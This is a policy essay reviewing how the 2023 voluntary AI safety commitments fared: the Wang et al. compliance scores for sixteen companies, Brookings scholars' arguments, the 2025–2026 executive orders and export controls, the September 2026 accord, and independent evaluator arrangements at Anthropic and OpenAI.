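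Keller wrote that training large models takes a lot of energy, often from non-renewable sources, and that companies did not always collect or disclose the figures, despite claims of carbon neutrality. Besides a voluntary pledge to be more open about this, he wanted the United States to become a leader in requiring such reports. He thought it was falling behind the European Union and Britain, which had begun to strengthen reporting on carbon emissions and water use.

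Such a pledge would lack enforcement, like the other eight, but it would be easier to check than most of them. Electricity and water use is metered, and a company that published a false figure would be making the kind of specific public claim that Section 5 covers. It would be harder to deal with a company that publishes nothing, or that reports the energy used to train a model but not the energy used to run it. Only a reporting requirement with set definitions would address those omissions.

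## How the judgments have held up since 2023

### Scoring the sixteen companies

For two years nobody checked systematically whether the companies were keeping their promises. The fullest account in that time was a July 2024 *MIT Technology Review* article, for which a reporter asked the seven original signatories what they had done and got six replies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each tied to wording in the White House text, with seven on public reporting, for example, and two on bounties. They answered all 30 for each of the 16 signatories.

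The researchers counted only what a company had published by December 31, 2024, such as research papers, model documentation, blog posts and security policies. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For promises about particular models, they looked at the company's flagship. Two authors scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributed much of this to the commitments' vague wording.

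OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, came last with 13%. Wang and colleagues reported an average of 53% in the full paper but 52% in the abstract of the conference version.

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. The table shows where the groups differed, using group averages calculated from the paper's company scores.

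| Commitment | July 2023 signatories | September 2023 signatories | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 75% | 38% | 53% |
| Model weight security | 38% | 0% | 17% |
| Bounties for outsiders | 71% | 6% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 100% | 97% | 92% |
| Public reports | 76% | 61% | 64% |
| Research on social harms | 71% | 41% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 35% |

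The watermarking scores are inflated because companies that don't generate audio or images got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

Signing early probably matters less than the averages suggest. Inflection was one of the first seven and scored 37%, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. The other six early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum and took the top six places. Wang and colleagues suspected that the first signatories' businesses fit the commitments better. This is plausible, since a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models has less reason to run a large red-teaming program.

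The scores also can't show that the commitments changed companies' behavior, because no comparable scores exist from before July 2023. Some of these companies might have published the same documents anyway.

### Model weights: neglect or silence?

The commitment to secure model weights looks like the clearest failure, but it is also the one outsiders are least able to judge. Wang and colleagues asked one question about each of the three promised measures (restricted access, an insider threat program and a secure environment). They gave no credit for general cloud security, only for measures specific to the weights or, for insider threats, to the company's models or AI services.

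OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got credit for two of the three measures, and Amazon and Google each got credit for one. The other eleven companies got zero, so the average is 17%. The paper also gives an average of 23%, because one of its tables shows Palantir with credit for all three measures. But it also lists Palantir among the companies at zero and says that no company received full marks, so 17% seems more reliable.

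Anthropic's score was based on public documents. The company had published a description of its security plans, including controls that require two people to approve sensitive actions, and its safety policy referred to an insider risk program. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy covered tools for managing access but did not specifically apply them to model weights. Outsiders cannot tell from these documents how many employees could copy the weights, or whether the controls would stop one who tried.

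A point means that a company described a safeguard, and a zero means that the researchers found no adequate description. A zero does not show a broken promise, because only the sixth commitment requires public reports. Companies also have a reason to say little about security, since the details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accepted this but pointed out that at least one company had disclosed each of the three measures. Merely disclosing that an insider threat program exists would probably not help a thief.

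Some of the zeros may have more to do with a company's type of business than with its security. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's flagship model, Llama 3.3, so the commitment mattered only until the model's release. Several of the September signatories develop few models of their own. Some of the eleven may well have neglected their security, but the public evidence doesn't show which.

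### Which Brookings arguments the scores support

The results support Wheeler and Levin most strongly on the need for someone to check compliance. Companies sometimes graded themselves generously, and two such claims would probably have stood if nobody had examined them. Salesforce took credit for a bug bounty program without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Meta counted its public model documentation as information sharing, although Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing more than was already public.

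The same evidence supports the need for an auditor to verify compliance with their purchasing rule, because an official in 2024 could not have distinguished a company that failed to protect its model weights from one that protected them without disclosing it.

The wide range of scores also fits Wheeler and Levin's weakest-link argument, but doesn't prove it. The researchers scored each company only once, so they could not detect a race to the bottom. They did not score companies that had never signed, and they measured disclosure rather than harm. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two highest scorers, are the two original signatories that the FTC investigated in 2026 over safety incidents.

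Turner Lee's claim that the companies were willing to report on what their systems could and could not do holds up in part. All sixteen described their flagship system's capabilities, and twelve described its specific limitations. OpenAI was one of the four that got no credit for the latter. Only five published evaluations of severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. Companies were most willing to publish information that helps sell a product. Watermarking, Turner Lee's example of progress, was a good choice because it turned out to be the strongest area.

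Korinek's worry that the government could see very little of the most advanced AI work also looks justified. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The other fourteen companies had joined the institute's consortium, but the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share such information with the government.

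The study provides no evidence on whether the commitments discouraged legislation or whether courts would block the FTC from enforcing them. It also does not test Keller's case for reporting on energy and water.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what counts as sufficient evidence, fit each company's role in the industry, and require public reports, perhaps six months after signing. These changes are more modest than a supervised code, but they would still have resolved many of the scores of zero.

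### After the executive order

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on his first day in office, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq (2026). Wheeler had warned in 2023 that the next president could do this. The revocation ended the order's reporting requirements for developers of the largest models.

The repeal of Biden's executive order on AI did not cancel the commitments, which were promises by the companies and had never depended on the order. The commitments were weaker than the order but outlasted it, at least on paper. The Biden administration had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but President Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, had little reason to do the same.

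Brookings scholars had reviewed the order less than three months earlier, just before the November 2024 election. The review's introduction, Brookings (2024), mentions "voluntary agreements made with industry stakeholders" as one item on the White House's list of achievements. None of the six contributors discussed the July 2023 commitments by name.

Courtney Radsch came closest, writing that technology giants could not be expected to regulate themselves and that "voluntary commitments have been shown to be insufficient." As evidence, she cited growing surveillance and data collection, and violations of privacy, contracts and copyright. The 2023 commitments address only privacy among these subjects, and only in general terms, so her remark is better read as a judgment on self-regulation as a whole than as a finding about the eight promises. Like Wheeler and Levin, she wanted the government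 to use its buying power, but with labor, environmental and copyright conditions attached.

Turner Lee noted that Trump planned to revoke the order and again asked Congress to put its protections into law. The review's introduction was more hopeful, suggesting that much of the order might survive a repeal because federal agencies were already doing the work. That could be true of guidance for the agencies themselves, but not of reporting duties that rested on the president's authority.

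### Wheeler's 2026 critique

On March 20, 2026, the Trump administration released a national policy framework for AI, made up largely of recommendations to Congress. Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former assistant attorney general for antitrust, responded eleven days later in a Brookings piece, *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They agreed with goals such as protecting children but thought the framework ignored the main question, "Who is in charge of those in charge?"

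Wheeler and Baer's argument was about the power of a few companies, which control the leading models, the computing capacity to run them and the software that connects them to other products. In their view, this control lets the companies decide who can build on AI and at what cost, and leave society to bear the harm. They wanted fair access to these systems, enforceable rules and an expert federal agency to set standards of behavior, writing that "accountability is voluntary" without such action.

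Wheeler took a harder line in this article than he had on the commitments in September 2023, but he already supported a digital regulator then, so his remedy changed less than his tone. He still wanted Congress to act, but now on the companies' power as well as the harms it produced. The article does not mention the 2023 commitments. Its disclosure names Google, Amazon and Meta as Brookings donors, though their funding evidently did not soften his criticism.

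Wheeler and Baer considered concentrated power a more immediate danger than machines escaping human control. Events soon complicated that ranking. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, and the administration's next action on AI addressed models' capabilities, regardless of who owned them.

### A voluntary order with pressure behind it

Trump signed the new executive order on June 2, 2026. It asks companies to give the government access to "covered frontier models" for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency runs a classified process for deciding which models are covered, and the Treasury leads a clearinghouse where companies and the government can find and fix software flaws. Ferren and Nguyen write in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, for the Council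 on Foreign Relations, that Trump nearly signed a version with a 90-day window in May but withdrew it over fears that it would hold back American companies in competition with China.

The request is more specific than the 2023 promise on information sharing because it names a recipient and a review period. It is also much narrower, since the earlier promises covered discrimination and biological weapons as well as hacking.

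Ferren expected the leading companies to cooperate, if only to prevent stricter rules. Nguyen thought success would depend less on the legal text than on whether both sides treated the access as real collaboration. The order states that it does not authorize a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. It received approval for a broad launch in July. By early August the administration had reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary program but would not publish it.

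In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), written for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, Adam Conner argued that the result was effectively a licensing system. He accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate but objected that Congress had not authorized such a system and that companies and the public could not see its rules. The timing supports, but does not prove, his view that OpenAI had Anthropic's treatment in mind. OpenAI might also have cooperated for the reason Ferren gave.

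In 2023, the Brookings scholars mostly compared promises that companies could ignore with rules that Congress would pass. By the summer of 2026, companies were making voluntary arrangements with an administration that had just shown it could take a model off the market. Villasenor came closest to anticipating this with his legal objection to the Defense Production Act, since export controls raise a similar concern.

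In July 2026, Beier and MacCarthy complained that political and industry leaders had swung between promoting AI, leaving companies to regulate themselves, and demanding strict approval before release. They wanted Congress to settle the matter with a law that gave civil society and the people affected by AI a say. An unpublished framework fell far short of the audited licensing that MacCarthy favored.

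At the G7 summit in June, AI executives proposed a shared process for setting standards. In *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), written for Brookings, Wheeler advised accepting the offer but adding governments and civil society to the process and making the results binding. This would extend the supervised code internationally and partly fix the weakness of a purely American code, although China is not in the G7.

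### The September accord and the outside evaluators

The next set of promises came on September 29, 2026, when six companies signed an accord with Trump, as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had been among the seven original signatories in 2023. Nvidia had joined the 2023 commitments in their second round, and xAI had never signed them. The other three original signatories, Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection, did not sign the accord.

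The accord addresses a gap in the 2023 text by requiring each company to hire an outside auditor. Trump described the arrangement more loosely, telling reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other," as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

Wheeler had already argued that month against relying on the industry, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026), he criticized the accord for leaving companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. This criticism is fair because an auditor can accurately report that a company follows its internal controls even if those controls are weak.

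Reactions outside Brookings varied. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord "in many ways a positive step" toward a standard for self-regulation but said it left other questions unanswered (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Nguyen had moved closer to Wheeler's position even before the signing. He described voluntary commitments by AI companies as a start but called for enforceable standards and independent oversight in *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, for the Council on Foreign Relations.

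Anthropic and OpenAI then gave independent evaluators internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit METR would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

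Evaluators with this kind of access could answer questions that Wang and colleagues could not, such as whether a safeguard described in a policy exists in practice. But Anthropic and OpenAI already disclosed more than almost any other company, and they chose the evaluators and agreed the terms themselves. The arrangements provide no information about the eleven companies that scored zero on model weights.
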